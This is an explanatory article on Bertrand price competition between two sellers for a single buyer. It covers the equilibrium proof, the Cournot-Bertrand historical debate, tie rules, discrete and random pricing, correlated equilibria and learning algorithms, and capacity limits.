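# Bertrand competition for a single customer: why two sellers are enough to bring the competitive price, and when the same holds for algorithms

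## Two sellers, one buyer and the competitive price

Bertrand competition is an economic model in which sellers of an identical product each set a price and buyers choose the cheapest. It is named after Joseph Bertrand, a French mathematician who in 1883 wrote a short, unfriendly review of a book on mathematical economics by Augustin Cournot. The model's central result is that two sellers are enough for full competition. Each has a reason to charge slightly less than the other, so the price falls to the cost of supplying the product, as it would with many sellers. Economists use the model as a reference point when they study markets with few firms. Computer scientists have since applied the argument to online platforms, which compete for users through the quality of their algorithms and often charge nothing.

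### The game

The smallest market in which the argument works has two sellers and one buyer. The sellers offer the same good, and supplying it would cost either of them 60. The buyer wants one unit and would pay up to 100 for it. The sellers set their prices, p₁ and p₂, at the same time, so neither sees the other's price first. The buyer then buys from the cheaper seller, as long as that price is no higher than 100, and the game ends. Everyone knows the costs, the buyer's limit and the order of moves.

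The 60 is the sellers' marginal cost, c, the cost of supplying one more unit. With only one buyer, that is the cost of serving this buyer, and a seller who loses the sale spends nothing. The 100 is the buyer's reservation price, v, the most the buyer is willing to pay. The game also needs a tie-breaking rule for who gets the buyer when both offers are equally good. The usual choice is a coin toss, which corresponds to two firms splitting a larger market in half.

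For prices up to 100, seller 1 earns p₁ − c if its price is lower than seller 2's and nothing if it is higher. If the prices are equal, it earns (p₁ − c)/2 on average. A buyer who pays p gains v − p. Any sale at a price between 60 and 100 creates a total gain of 40, and the price determines how the buyer and seller share it.

Economists predict the prices by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Suppose both sellers ask 80. Each gets the buyer half the time at a margin of 20, for an average profit of 10. If seller 1 asks 79 while seller 2 stays at 80, seller 1 gets the buyer for certain and earns 19. So asking 80 each is not an equilibrium, even though both sellers would gladly stay there if each could trust the other. Offering slightly better terms than the rival to take the whole sale is called undercutting. According to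 *Oligopoly made simple* (2007), an introduction to markets with few sellers, Nash equilibrium is the concept economists use most in this field, and it applies best to a one-off game with perfect information. The game with one buyer meets both conditions.

A seller may also choose its price at random, for example by rolling a die and asking 70 on a six and 90 otherwise. Choosing among several actions with set probabilities is called a mixed strategy, and an equilibrium can consist of mixed strategies as well as fixed prices. Random pricing matters here because a seller cannot be sure of undercutting a price that its rival has yet to draw.

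The competitive benchmark is the outcome of a market with many sellers, where price equals marginal cost. If one seller asked 65 for something that others could supply at 60, a competitor would accept 64, and then another would accept 63. In the example, the benchmark price is 60.

### Why the result is surprising

A seller with no rival charges 100, the most the buyer will pay, and keeps the whole gain of 40. With a second seller, the only equilibrium price is 60 and the buyer keeps the 40. Adding more sellers doesn't change the price, because it is already at the competitive benchmark.

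Economists use the name Bertrand paradox for what Lagerlöf describes as the suggestion that two firms suffice to eliminate all market power. Most people would expect the buyer to gain more gradually as sellers are added, and Georgiadis, in *Module 1*, a set of lecture notes on pricing, calls the result "Tough to believe!" *Bertrand and the long run* (Burguet and Sákovics, 2017) finds the model realistic but its result plainly unrealistic. It argues that there is no real paradox, since zero profit comes from the special assumption that every unit costs the same to make. If each extra unit costs more to make than the last, two firms can price at marginal cost and still make money on the cheaper units.

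### Cournot's two springs

The gradual version came first, in Cournot's *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838). He imagines two men who each own a mineral spring. The springs supply the same market with water of the same quality, and Cournot at first ignores the cost of production. Because the water is identical, it has one price, p, and total sales D depend on that price. Each owner takes the quantity the other sells as given and chooses the quantity that brings him the most money.

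An owner with no competitor would choose the price at which

D + p · dD/dp = 0.

Here dD/dp is the change in sales when the price goes up by one, a negative number. Raising the price by one brings in an extra D on the units still sold and costs p for every sale lost, and at the best price the two cancel. With two owners, Cournot's condition becomes D + 2p · dD/dp = 0, and with n owners it becomes

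D + np · dD/dp = 0.

The n appears because each owner sells only a share D/n of the water, so he gains only D/n when the price rises by one. But he bears the whole loss of sales himself, since he expects his rivals' quantities to stay the same. He therefore has less reason to raise the price than a monopolist would, and less still with each owner who joins.

Suppose total sales are 120 − p, as in the textbook chapter *Imperfect Competition*. Then dD/dp is −1 and Cournot's condition gives a price of 120/(n + 1). The table compares these prices with those that undercutting would produce.

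| Number of sellers | Springs, each owner choosing a quantity | Springs, owners undercutting each other | One buyer, c = 60 and v = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| 2 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| 11 | 10 | 0 | 60 |

Cournot also asked why two owners do not keep the monopoly price, which would earn both of them more. At a price of 60 they sell 30 units each and take in 1,800 each. But if one expects the other to go on selling 30, his best quantity is 45. The price then drops to 45, and he takes in 2,025 while the other takes in 1,350. The other owner responds by selling 37.5, the first then cuts back to 41.25, and the changes shrink until both sell 40 at a price of 40 and take in 1,600 each. Cournot concluded that the monopoly price could last only through a "formal engagement" between the owners. He drew the sequence of replies as a staircase converging on a single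 point, which economists now recognise as a Nash equilibrium.

### What Bertrand objected to

Cournot's book found few readers for decades. Bertrand reviewed it forty-five years later in the *Journal des Savants*, together with a new book by Léon Walras, an economist at Lausanne who presented himself as Cournot's follower and had complained that nobody in France had ever reviewed Cournot. According to the HET Website, a reference site on the history of economics, Bertrand once told Walras that applying mathematics to economics was like "undertaking the study of hydraulics with muddy liquids". Dos Santos Ferreira, in *The Case against Market Perfection*, calls the ten-page review Bertrand's only well-known work in economics and presumes that he meant it as an attack on the use of mathematics in the field.

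Bertrand's review discusses the springs in one paragraph. *The "Cournot-Bertrand Debate"* (Magnan de Bornier, 1992) prints an English translation of the full review. Bertrand first observes that the two owners would do best to associate, or at least to agree on a common price. He says that Cournot rejects this outcome and supposes instead that one owner lowers his price to attract buyers and the other replies by going lower still. Bertrand objects that this process has no solution because there is "no limit to the downward movement". Whatever their common price, he argues, an owner who alone reduces his own will attract all the buyers and so double his revenue, "if his rival lets him do so".

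At the monopoly price of 60, each owner takes in 1,800. If one drops to 59 and the other stays at 60, the first sells 61 units and takes in 3,599. Undercutting is also profitable at Cournot's equilibrium price of 40, where each owner takes in 1,600. An owner who drops to 39 sells 81 units and takes in 3,159. If all buyers move to the cheaper spring, Cournot's price of 40 cannot last.

Bertrand's paragraph gives no lower limit for the price. He never wrote that it would settle at marginal cost, and Magnan de Bornier doubts that he thought so. Bertrand was an excellent mathematician, he argues, and would hardly have written "no solution" to mean a solution with zero profits. Bertrand may have imagined a price war that went below cost, or he may never have considered where it would end. He uses the word "solution" only for the agreement between the owners, so Magnan de Bornier concludes that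 Bertrand expected the two to collude.

He also thinks that Bertrand misread Cournot. In Cournot's model, water from the two springs must sell at the same price, so the undercutting that Bertrand describes cannot happen. Each owner expects the other's output to stay constant. Cournot knew that this expectation was wrong, but Bertrand treats it as Cournot's own mistake.

The translation supports Magnan de Bornier on the missing price floor. His further claim, that Bertrand in no way assumed owners who take each other's price as fixed, is harder to accept fully. Bertrand's owner doubles his revenue if his rival lets him, which means the rival's price stays fixed. The modern model rests on the same idea, even if Bertrand offered it as a criticism of someone else and did not develop it.

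In 1896 the economist Vilfredo Pareto warned readers of Bertrand not to believe that the price would keep falling forever.

### How the result became Bertrand's

The statement that modern students learn came from Irving Fisher (1898), in *Cournot and Mathematical Economics*, an article on the first English translation of Cournot's book. Cournot had assumed that each seller takes his rival's output as fixed. Fisher thought it more natural to suppose that each takes his rival's price as fixed. Then, he wrote, "each would undersell the other as long as any profit remained", and the final result would be the same as under unlimited competition. On the next page he credits Cournot with showing that price equals marginal cost under unlimited competition. A footnote to the sentence on underselling lists Bertrand first, then Alfred Marshall, Pareto and Francis Edgeworth.

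Fisher himself did not believe the hypothesis. He wrote that no businessman assumes his rival's price or output will stay fixed, any more than a chess player assumes his opponent will let him capture a knight. A seller might also hold his price steady to avoid provoking a rate war. Fisher thought Edgeworth had given the fullest treatment of the problem. Edgeworth had concluded that when sellers have limited capacity, prices would oscillate without settling.

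For the next thirty years most economists sided with Edgeworth and held that a market with two sellers has no determinate price. Magnan de Bornier traces how that changed. In 1929 Edward Chamberlin found that if each seller expects the other's price to stay unchanged, the price of water that costs nothing to produce falls to zero, and he mentioned Bertrand in the same passage. In an article that year, Harold Hotelling wrote that Cournot had concealed his fallacy by using quantities as the variables "instead of the prices", a contrast that Bertrand had not drawn. In the 1929 edition of his textbook *The Economics of Welfare*, Arthur Pigou reported that the outcome with two sellers was indeterminate. By 1932, having read Hotelling, he wrote that sellers who take each other's price as given end up at the competitive output.

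Heinrich von Stackelberg wrote in 1934 that Cournot's sellers follow a quantity policy and Bertrand's follow a price policy. In 1940 George Stigler presented the two as rival theories. In his account, Bertrand's seller assumes that the other's price doesn't depend on his own, even after a hundred retaliatory price cuts. Magnan de Bornier traces the textbook version to Stigler's article and calls that version a legend.

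Textbooks still simplify this history. *Imperfect Competition* credits Bertrand with first proposing the model, citing his 1883 review, and gives its equilibrium as both firms charging marginal cost. Magnan de Bornier quotes similar sentences from leading works of the 1980s and remarks that their authors often refer to Bertrand but never quote him. Dimand and Dore (1999) support him in *Cournot, Bertrand, and game theory*, concluding that Bertrand did not present a model in which two sellers choose prices, and that Fisher contributed to the myth that he did.

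Scholars agree less about Cournot. Magnan de Bornier holds that Cournot's sellers always work through prices, and that quantities appear in the springs chapter for mathematical convenience. Morrison (1999), in *Dimand-Dore on cournot-bertrand*, argues instead that Cournot knowingly treated both price and quantity rivalry. Cournot's later chapter on copper and zinc, which manufacturers combine to make brass, favours Morrison because each of two monopolists there chooses a price. But copper and zinc are complements, so neither seller can take the other's customers. Lambertini and Mosca (2014), in *The Bertrand Paradox, the Useless Auctioneer and the Launhardt Model*, name Wilhelm Launhardt, who published in 1885, as the first to model price competition between two sellers of rival goods. Dos Santos Ferreira (2025), in *Have We Done with the Cournot-Bertrand Debate?*, argues that the original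 texts contrast accommodating and fierce conduct more than they contrast price and quantity as choice variables.

None of this affects the mathematics, and the name has stuck. But it does make the 1883 review poor authority for the claim that two sellers bring the competitive price, so that claim needs a separate argument.

Bertrand and Cournot both wrote about springs with many customers, not a single buyer. In the part of his review that deals with Walras, Bertrand objected to replacing many small buyers with one large one. He imagined two buyers who each want a hundred hectolitres of wheat, one willing to pay at most twenty francs and the other willing to pay any price. If only a hundred hectolitres are sold at twenty francs, the price afterwards depends on which of the two bought them. This difficulty cannot arise with one buyer and one unit, because there is only one sale.

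## Why undercutting ends at marginal cost

The claim that two sellers bring the competitive price rests on a short list of premises. In the example with a cost of 60 and a buyer who will pay up to 100, they are:

- The two products are identical, so the buyer compares only prices.
- Supplying the buyer costs either seller 60, and a seller who loses the sale spends nothing.
- The sellers set their prices at the same time and can choose any amount, including fractions of a penny.
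- There is one sale, and the game ends with it.
- The buyer sees both prices and takes the cheaper offer if it is no higher than 100.
- Either seller can supply everything the buyer wants.

Under these premises, with ties broken by a fair coin, the only equilibrium in fixed prices is for both sellers to ask 60. Amir and Evstigneev (2017), in *A new look at the classical Bertrand duopoly*, point out that it follows almost immediately that this is an equilibrium, whatever the demand, but ruling out any others requires further assumptions and a proof.

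### The proof by cases

The proof divides all possible pairs of prices into cases and shows, for each, whether either seller could gain by changing only its own price.

Suppose the prices differ and both are above the cost of 60, say 80 and 90. Seller 2, asking 90, earns nothing because the buyer takes the cheaper offer. By asking 79 it would earn 19. This step depends on seller 2 being able to supply the buyer and on the sellers having equal costs, since a seller whose cost was 85 would have no reason to go below 80. Seller 1 would also gain by changing its price, because at 89 it would still get the buyer and earn 29 instead of 20. If both sellers ask more than 100, nobody buys, and either of them could earn 40 by asking 100.

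If both sellers ask the same price p above cost, each earns (p − 60)/2 on average. A seller who cuts its price by a small amount e gets the buyer for certain and earns p − e − 60, which is more whenever e is less than (p − 60)/2. At a common price of 80, any cut smaller than 10 is profitable, and at 60.10, any cut smaller than 0.05 is. The products must be identical, because a buyer willing to pay 10 extra for seller 2's version would ignore a cut of 1 by seller 1. It also matters that the sellers choose prices simultaneously and compete for only one sale, because the rival can't respond before the buyer chooses or retaliate in a later sale.

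When one seller asks 60, which is its marginal cost, and the other asks 70, the cheaper seller makes the sale but earns nothing. It could ask 69, keep the buyer and earn 9. Again, the rival cannot see the change and respond before the buyer chooses.

If both ask 60, neither can do better. A seller who asks 61 loses the buyer and still earns nothing, and one who asks 59 wins the buyer but loses 1. The assumption that either seller can serve the buyer alone matters most here, because if the rival sometimes had nothing to sell, asking 61 would sometimes earn a profit.

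In the last case, the lowest price is below 60. A seller asking that price loses money whenever it gets the buyer, and would lose nothing by asking 60. This gives the lower limit on price that is missing from Bertrand's paragraph about the springs. It holds only if the seller spends the 60 only when it makes the sale. A fishmonger whose fish won't keep until tomorrow has already spent the money, so he would rather sell at any price above zero than not sell, and two such fishmongers would undercut each other to zero.

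Amir and Evstigneev prove that one condition is necessary and sufficient for marginal cost to be the only equilibrium in fixed prices. For every price p above cost, there must be a lower price, still above cost, at which a seller with the whole market would earn more than half of what it would earn at p. With one buyer the condition holds, because any price more than halfway from 60 to p will do. Amir and Evstigneev also show that marginal cost is the only such equilibrium whenever demand never rises with price and someone would buy at some price above cost. The result therefore holds even though one buyer's demand drops from one unit to none at 100, instead of changing smoothly with price as textbooks usually assume.

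The condition fails if the buyer thinks any offer below 90 is a fraud. Both sellers could then ask 90 and earn 15 each on average, and neither could gain by undercutting.

### When the two offers are equal

The sellers charge the same price in equilibrium, but with equal costs the result depends very little on using a fair coin to break the tie. If the buyer chooses seller 1 nine times out of ten when prices are equal, then at a common price of 80 seller 2 earns 2 on average and can get almost 20 by undercutting. Even if seller 1 always won ties, seller 2 would still undercut any common price above the cost of 60, and at 60 neither seller could gain by changing its price. The result also holds if the buyer buys from neither seller when prices are equal.

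A tie that pays both sellers in full changes the result. Suppose that at equal prices the buyer takes one unit from each seller, at up to 100 apiece, but at unequal prices buys a single unit from the cheaper one. At a common price of 80, each seller earns 20 and would earn less by undercutting. Every common price from 60 to 100 becomes an equilibrium. Hoernig (2005), in *Bertrand Equilibria and Sharing Rules*, calls a sharing rule "tie-decreasing" if a tied seller earns less than it would by making all the sales at the same price. He proves that all sellers earn zero profit in every equilibrium, including those with random pricing, if the rule is tie-decreasing, profits have an upper limit, and a slight price cut never causes a sudden drop in the profit of a seller who has the whole market. Edwards and Routledge (2023), in *Existence and uniqueness of Nash equilibrium in discontinuous Bertrand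 games*, extend the analysis to rules under which a tied seller may earn more than a lone one.

Ties also matter more when the cost per unit is not constant. Hoernig compares a crowd of small buyers who split evenly between tied sellers with a single large buyer who picks one of them at random. In one of his examples, with the numbers scaled up, total sales are 10 − p and a seller that makes any sales pays a fixed 16. A lone seller breaks even at a price of 2, where it sells 8 units and takes in 16. If two sellers tie at that price and split the crowd, each takes in 8, pays 16 and loses money. Hoernig shows that this game has no equilibrium of any kind. With one large buyer, only the chosen seller pays the 16, and both asking 2 is an equilibrium. When each unit costs the same to supply, the two kinds of tie give the same average profit, which may be why economists paid them little attention.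 Picking a seller at random is still a standard way to break a tie for one buyer, and *Bertrand Competition Under Uncertainty* uses it for a single consumer who wants one unit and will pay at most v.

### Prices in whole numbers

The proof assumes sellers can cut their prices by as little as they like, but real prices move in steps. If the sellers in the example can ask only whole numbers, there are three equilibria.

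| Both sellers ask | Each earns on average | A seller who cuts by 1 earns | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | −1 | Yes |
| 61 | 0.50 | 0 | Yes |
| 62 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 63 | 1.50 | 2 | No |

When both sellers charge the same price, neither gains by raising it, because the buyer would go to the other. At 62, a seller who cuts the price earns the same as before, so neither has a reason to cut. From 63 upwards, a cut raises the seller's profit, and the gain grows with the price. No pair of unequal prices is an equilibrium. At 61 and 62, for instance, the seller charging 62 earns nothing and could earn 0.50 on average by matching the lower price.

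The equilibrium at 62 exists only because this buyer wants one unit at any price up to 100. Hasker (2026), in *A Critique of Continuous Models in Game Theory*, works out the case where lower prices bring more sales. There, cutting from 62 to 61 also sells more units, so it raises profit, and the equilibria are marginal cost and one step above it. He also shows that letting sellers randomize their prices adds no other equilibria. Hasker thinks economists should prefer price steps to the usual continuous model. With whole-number prices, the best reply to a price of 80 is 79. In the continuous model there is no best reply, because 79.999 earns more than 79.99, and so on.

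The extra equilibria stay close to cost. When prices move in pennies, the equilibrium prices are 60.00, 60.01 and 60.02. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) proves a similar general bound for a market in which the highest price is 1 and prices move in steps of 1/k. No equilibrium in that market uses a price above 2/k, even when sellers choose prices at random.

With price steps, sellers can also reach a low price purely by ruling out bad choices. Suppose the lowest permitted price is 61. Prices above 100 never sell, so nobody asks them. Against a rival at 100, asking 99 earns 39 and asking 100 earns 20. Against a rival at 99, asking 99 earns 19.50 and asking 100 earns nothing. Against a cheaper rival, both prices earn nothing, but a seller who usually asks 99 and very occasionally asks 61 earns more on average than one who always asks 100, whatever the rival does. So no sensible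 seller asks 100. Once both sellers know that, the same reasoning rules out 99, then 98, and so on down.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a chapter of lecture notes on imperfect competition, applies this argument to a market with prices in pennies, no costs and sales that rise as the price falls, and only the lowest price, 0.01, survives. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) proves a similar result for any number of sellers when every permitted price is above cost and the steps between prices are small enough. With one buyer, the process stops slightly sooner and leaves both 61 and 62, because a seller whose rival charges 62 earns the same at either price.

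If the sellers may also ask 60, their marginal cost, the argument fails. Against a rival at 60, a seller earns nothing at any price from 60 up, so every such price is a best reply and none can be ruled out. Marginal-cost pricing therefore requires both sellers to reason well and to predict each other's price correctly. Nash equilibrium assumes that their predictions are correct.

### Random prices

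When a single buyer will pay at most 100, sellers cannot protect a profit by randomizing their prices, even though random prices are harder to undercut than fixed ones.

Suppose that in some equilibrium seller 1 earns a positive profit on average. It must then sometimes ask noticeably more than 60, so seller 2 could also profit by always asking a little more than 60. Both sellers therefore earn a positive profit on average. They must share the same highest price, because a price above the rival's highest never sells. If both sometimes ask exactly that price, either gains by asking slightly less, as with fixed prices. If one never asks exactly that price, the other's chance of a sale shrinks towards zero as its price approaches the top. A sale brings in at most 40, so the average profit from those prices shrinks towards zero too. But a seller only randomises among prices that earn the same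 average profit, so it would drop the prices near the top, and the supposed equilibrium fails. *A Note on Undominated Bertrand Equilibria* (Kartik, 2010) uses the same two cases for sellers with unequal costs.

This argument depends on the limit of 40. In his objection to Walras, Bertrand imagined a wheat buyer willing to pay any price, and two sellers could profit from such a buyer. *Bertrand Competition*, a lecture note, gives the pricing strategy for sellers with no costs. When the cost is 60, the strategy has each seller pick a price at random, with a chance of k/(p − 60) that it is more than p, for every p above 60 + k. Here k is each seller's average profit, which can be any positive amount.

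If k is 4, no seller asks less than 64. Each asks more than 100 one time in ten, more than 460 one time in a hundred and more than 4,060 one time in a thousand. A rival who asks 100 gets the buyer one time in ten at a margin of 40, and so earns 4 on average. At 460 it gets the buyer one time in a hundred at a margin of 400, and again earns 4 on average. Every price from 64 up earns the same average profit, so neither seller has a reason to change. If the buyer would pay at most 100, each seller's price would be too high to sell one time in ten. A seller would lower those prices to 100 or below, and its rival would then adjust.

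*A folk theorem for one-shot Bertrand games* (Baye and Morgan, 1999) shows that when monopoly profit has no upper limit, random pricing can give the sellers any positive, finite profits. *The possibility of mixed-strategy equilibria...* (Kaplan and Wettstein, 2000) shows that, for two identical sellers, equilibria other than marginal-cost pricing exist if and only if total revenue grows without limit as the price rises.

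Some familiar demand curves have this property. In one example from Kaplan and Wettstein, raising the price by 1% always loses less than 1% of sales, however high the price. In 2003 the economist Paul Klemperer concluded from such results that equilibria with large profits exist "for some standard demand curves". Kaplan and Wettstein had already called the condition unreasonable, because revenue has a limit in any conceivable market. Real buyers eventually run out of money. In the game with one buyer, any finite v caps the profit at v − c, so the question doesn't arise.

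### Private recommendations

Two sellers who draw their prices independently cannot protect a profit, but perhaps they could if something coordinated the draws. Game theorists study such coordination through correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A device picks a pair of prices at random and privately shows each seller its own price. The sellers are free to ignore it. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if each does best by obeying, given that the other obeys. In many games, such a device lets players earn more than they could in any Nash equilibrium.

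Jann and Schottmüller (2014), in *Correlated equilibria in homogenous good Bertrand competition*, prove that a device that recommends prices to the sellers cannot help them here as long as monopoly profit has a limit. Their proof finds a range of high recommendations that a seller would always rather disobey. They first show that the device can be treated as symmetric, because mixing it half and half with a copy that swaps the two sellers gives another device that sellers would obey and that earns them the same total. In the example, suppose the device sometimes makes the buyer pay prices up to 100. When both sellers hear a price above 90, each gets the buyer half the time. The margin is at most 40, so obeying earns a seller at most 20 per draw on average.

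Now let seller 1 ask 90 whenever it hears a higher price. It gets the buyer in all of these draws, at a margin of 30. In any draw where seller 1 hears more than 90 and its rival hears 90 or less, seller 1 would have lost the buyer anyway, so it loses nothing by the change. Since 30 is more than 20, seller 1 disobeys. The same reasoning works for any highest price above 60, with seller 1 moving down to three quarters of the highest margin. The sellers would therefore obey only a device that recommends 60 to both. A Nash equilibrium with random prices is a correlated equilibrium in which the recommendations are independent, so the proof also covers random pricing. It extends to more than two sellers.

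The result depends on sellers being able to react to the price they hear. A coarse correlated equilibrium has a weaker condition. Each seller decides in advance whether to obey the device or charge one fixed price regardless, and obeying only has to earn at least as much as any fixed price would against a rival who obeys. Suppose the device always recommends the same price to both sellers, between 70 and 100. The chance of a price above p is 10/(p − 60), which leaves a one-in-four chance of exactly 100. A seller who obeys earns about 11.90 on average. A seller who always charges 80 gets the buyer half the time at a margin of 20, and so earns 10, and no other fixed price earns more than that. Both sellers therefore obey, and the buyer pays about 84 on average. But a seller who could hear "90" and then charge 89 would do so, and the arrangement would no longer be an equilibrium.

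This matters for sellers who let software set their prices. Some learning programs guarantee only the weaker condition, that no single fixed price would have done better in hindsight. *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (2026) studies a market with constant demand, like that of one buyer, and prices in steps. It finds that profits can persist even when one seller meets the full condition and the other meets only the weaker one. These profits don't vanish as the steps get finer.

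*Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games* (2025) also notes that the coarse version has more than one solution when sellers can ask any price. It defines an intermediate condition under which, for suitable profit functions, every possible outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

### Why would anyone ask 60?

A seller who asks 60 earns nothing whatever its rival does. A seller who asks 61 also earns nothing if the rival asks less, but earns something if the rival asks 61 or more. Asking 61 is therefore never worse than asking 60 and sometimes better, so 60 is weakly dominated. Kartik calls this feature of the equilibrium unfortunate, and the objection is fair, because the only equilibrium requires both sellers to make a choice that each could improve on at no risk.

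If the rival asks 60, no other price earns a seller more than asking 60, so it is an equilibrium for both to ask 60. That gives a seller no positive reason to ask 60, and a seller with the slightest doubt about its rival would ask more. But this doubt doesn't move the price very far.

One version of this reply restricts prices to whole numbers. Asking 60 is then still weakly dominated, but asking 61 is not. Dixon (1993), in *Integer Pricing and Bertrand-Edgeworth Oligopoly with Strictly Convex Costs*, reports that Joseph Harrington preferred the equilibrium one step above cost for this reason. Dixon adds that a penny is not much of a difference, so zero profit may be a good approximation. Asking 62 is not weakly dominated either, since it earns more than 61 against a rival who asks 63, but the equilibrium at 62 is still only two steps from cost. Kartik shows that the difficulty also goes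 away when the sellers' costs differ. In every equilibrium without weakly dominated prices, the lower-cost seller then makes the sale at the other's cost.

Andersson, Argenton and Weibull (2010), in *Robustness to strategic uncertainty in price competition*, build the doubt into the model. Each seller has a rough idea of its rival's price but thinks the actual figure may be somewhat higher or lower. Let t be the typical size of the error, measured as the standard deviation of a bell curve. When both sellers ask the same price p, each thinks it has an even chance of being cheaper. Raising the price by a small amount then brings in that amount half the time. It also reduces the chance of a sale by about 0.4/t for each unit of increase, and every lost sale costs p − 60. The gain and the loss balance when

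p − 60 = 1.25t.

If sellers are typically unsure by 1, they ask 61.25. If they are unsure by 0.1, they ask about 60.13, and as the uncertainty disappears the price falls to 60. The dominated equilibrium is therefore the limit of equilibria in which every seller has a good reason for the price it asks. Two sellers who know very little about each other can also keep their prices well above cost. With an uncertainty of 10, both ask 72.50.

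## What the single buyer does in the argument

Undercutting is most effective when the market has one buyer who wants one unit. The sale cannot be split, so a seller with slightly better terms takes all of it. That seller needs only one unit in stock to fill the order. No other buyer can take the cheaper unit first, and no other buyer's purchase can make either offer better or worse, as it might on a platform whose algorithm learns from its users' data.

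One buyer is sufficient for these conditions but not necessary. Suppose ten buyers each want one unit and would each pay up to 100, and either seller could serve all ten at a cost of 60 per unit. Each buyer takes the lower price, whatever the other nine do. If both sellers ask 80, each serves five buyers on average and earns 100. A seller who cuts to 79 serves all ten and earns 190. Every profit in this market is ten times the profit with one buyer, so the same price changes are profitable and the equilibrium price is again 60. Profits scale this way because each unit costs the same to supply. In Hoernig's example with a fixed cost, an equilibrium that exists with one large buyer no longer exists when many buyers split between tied sellers.

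A single buyer is not always enough to bring the competitive price. If the buyer wants two units and each of the two sellers has only one, the buyer has to buy from both, so neither seller needs to undercut the other.

### When a seller can run out

Two sellers hold one unit each, at a cost of 60, and every buyer values a unit at 100. With one buyer, the sellers undercut each other to 60. If a second buyer arrives, both sellers ask 100. Each is certain to sell its only unit at any price up to 100, whatever the other asks, so a lower price would only reduce its profit.

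Now suppose seller A has two units while seller B still has one. Together they have more than the two buyers want, but 60 is not an equilibrium price. If B asks 60, A can ask 100 and earn 40, because B can serve only one buyer and the other can buy only from A. Wauthy (2014), in *From Bertrand to Cournot via Kreps and Scheinkman*, uses a similar example to show that a limit on one seller is enough to end marginal-cost pricing, because it gives the other seller a reason to raise its price. If the sellers had to serve everyone who accepted their price, B would have to find a second unit, A would have no leftover buyer, and the price would return to cost.

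No other pair of fixed prices is an equilibrium either. If B asks more than 80, A can earn more than 40 by undercutting B and selling both units. If B asks less than 80, A prefers to ask 100, and B would then prefer to ask 99.

| Buyers | Units A can supply | Units B can supply | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Both 60 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Both 60 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Random, between 80 and 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Both 100 |

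Suppose A and B take turns replying to each other's current price. A starts at 100, B asks 99, A asks 98, and the price keeps falling. When B reaches 79, A could ask 78 and earn 36 from two buyers, or go back to 100 and earn 40 from the buyer B can't serve. A goes back to 100, B follows to 99, and the price starts falling again. Economists call this an Edgeworth cycle, after Edgeworth's 1897 article on sellers with limited capacity.

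Nakano (2026) argues in *Re-examining Edgeworth's "Field of Competition"* that Edgeworth saw the cycle as continuing because there is no equilibrium to reach. In Maskin and Tirole's *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II*, cycles are instead an equilibrium. Sellers in their model look ahead and take turns choosing prices, and each bases its price only on the other's current one. The model also has equilibria in which the price stays constant, but in all of them profits remain clearly above the level that Bertrand's model predicts.

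If A and B set their prices once, at the same time, they randomise. A asks 100 half the time and otherwise picks a price between 80 and 100, for an average of about 94. B's average is about 88. A expects to earn 40 and B 20. A, which has more to sell, charges more on average because B sells nothing when A undercuts it, while A always has a buyer left over. B will therefore only risk a high price if A's prices are usually high too. Kreps and Scheinkman, in *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*, prove that the larger seller sets higher prices on average in a broad class of markets.

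Kruse, Reynolds and colleagues (1994) compared four theories of pricing with how sellers with limited capacity behaved in laboratory markets. Edgeworth cycles predicted prices better than random-price equilibrium, competitive pricing or tacit collusion did, although none of the theories fitted the data completely.

### Capacity first, then price

Sellers usually choose how much capacity to have. In the main result of Kreps and Scheinkman, two sellers first build capacity without seeing each other's choice. They then learn each other's capacity and set prices. The only outcome is the one Cournot predicted for sellers who choose quantities rather than prices.

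Suppose total sales are 120 − p at price p, and each unit of capacity costs 30 to build, after which production costs nothing. Without capacity limits, undercutting would bring the price down to 30. Under Cournot competition, the two sellers supply 30 units each and the price is 60.

The reasoning starts from the second stage. Suppose each seller has built 30 units. If both charge 60, they sell out and take in 1,800 each. A seller that cuts its price has no more units to sell, so it takes in less. A seller that raises its price to 61 loses one sale and takes in 1,769. So both charge 60, the price at which they just sell out.

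In the first stage, each seller can foresee this. Against a rival with 30 units, a seller who builds a moderate number of units, x, will sell them all at a price of 90 − x. Its profit is

x(90 − x) − 30x,

which is largest when x is 30. One more unit of capacity lowers the price for all the others, as one more unit of water did for Cournot's spring owners. Beyond 45 units, extra capacity adds nothing to expected revenue and still costs 30 per unit.

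The sellers could build enough capacity for a price war, but they would earn less by doing so. If each built 45 units, together enough to supply the market at the competitive price of 30, they would randomise their prices and earn about 56 each, compared with 900 each in the Cournot outcome. A seller that expected its rival to build 45 would do better to build 22.5 and sell them at 52.50, earning about 506.

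The result requires capacity to be costly. If capacity is free, there are other equilibria, including one in which both sellers build more than the market could ever use and the price is zero. Kreps and Scheinkman conclude that the timing of decisions matters as much as whether sellers choose prices or quantities, and they call it "witless" to argue in the abstract over whether Cournot or Bertrand was right. They do not present the model as a description of any actual industry.

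Wauthy calls the result as fragile as it is famous, since it can fail when the sellers' costs differ, when there are more than two sellers, or when buyers queue in a different order. The order matters because there aren't enough of the cheaper units for every buyer. Suppose two sellers each have one unit, which costs them 60, and one buyer would pay up to 100 and the other up to 70. If the buyer who would pay 100 always gets the cheaper unit, both sellers asking 70 is an equilibrium, because a seller who asked more would be left with the buyer who pays at most 70. But if the cheaper unit goes to either buyer at random, a seller who asks 100 while the other asks 70 sells half the time and earns 20 on average, compared with 10 at a price of 70.

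Kreps and Scheinkman assume that the keenest buyers go first. Bertrand had raised the same difficulty with his two wheat buyers.

### A buyer who may have asked only one seller

Even when there is only one buyer, sellers may not know whether they have a rival. *Bertrand Competition Under Uncertainty*, by Maarten Janssen and Eric Rasmusen, opens with a homeowner asking a carpenter to quote for a renovation. The carpenter thinks the homeowner has probably asked others too, but can't be sure.

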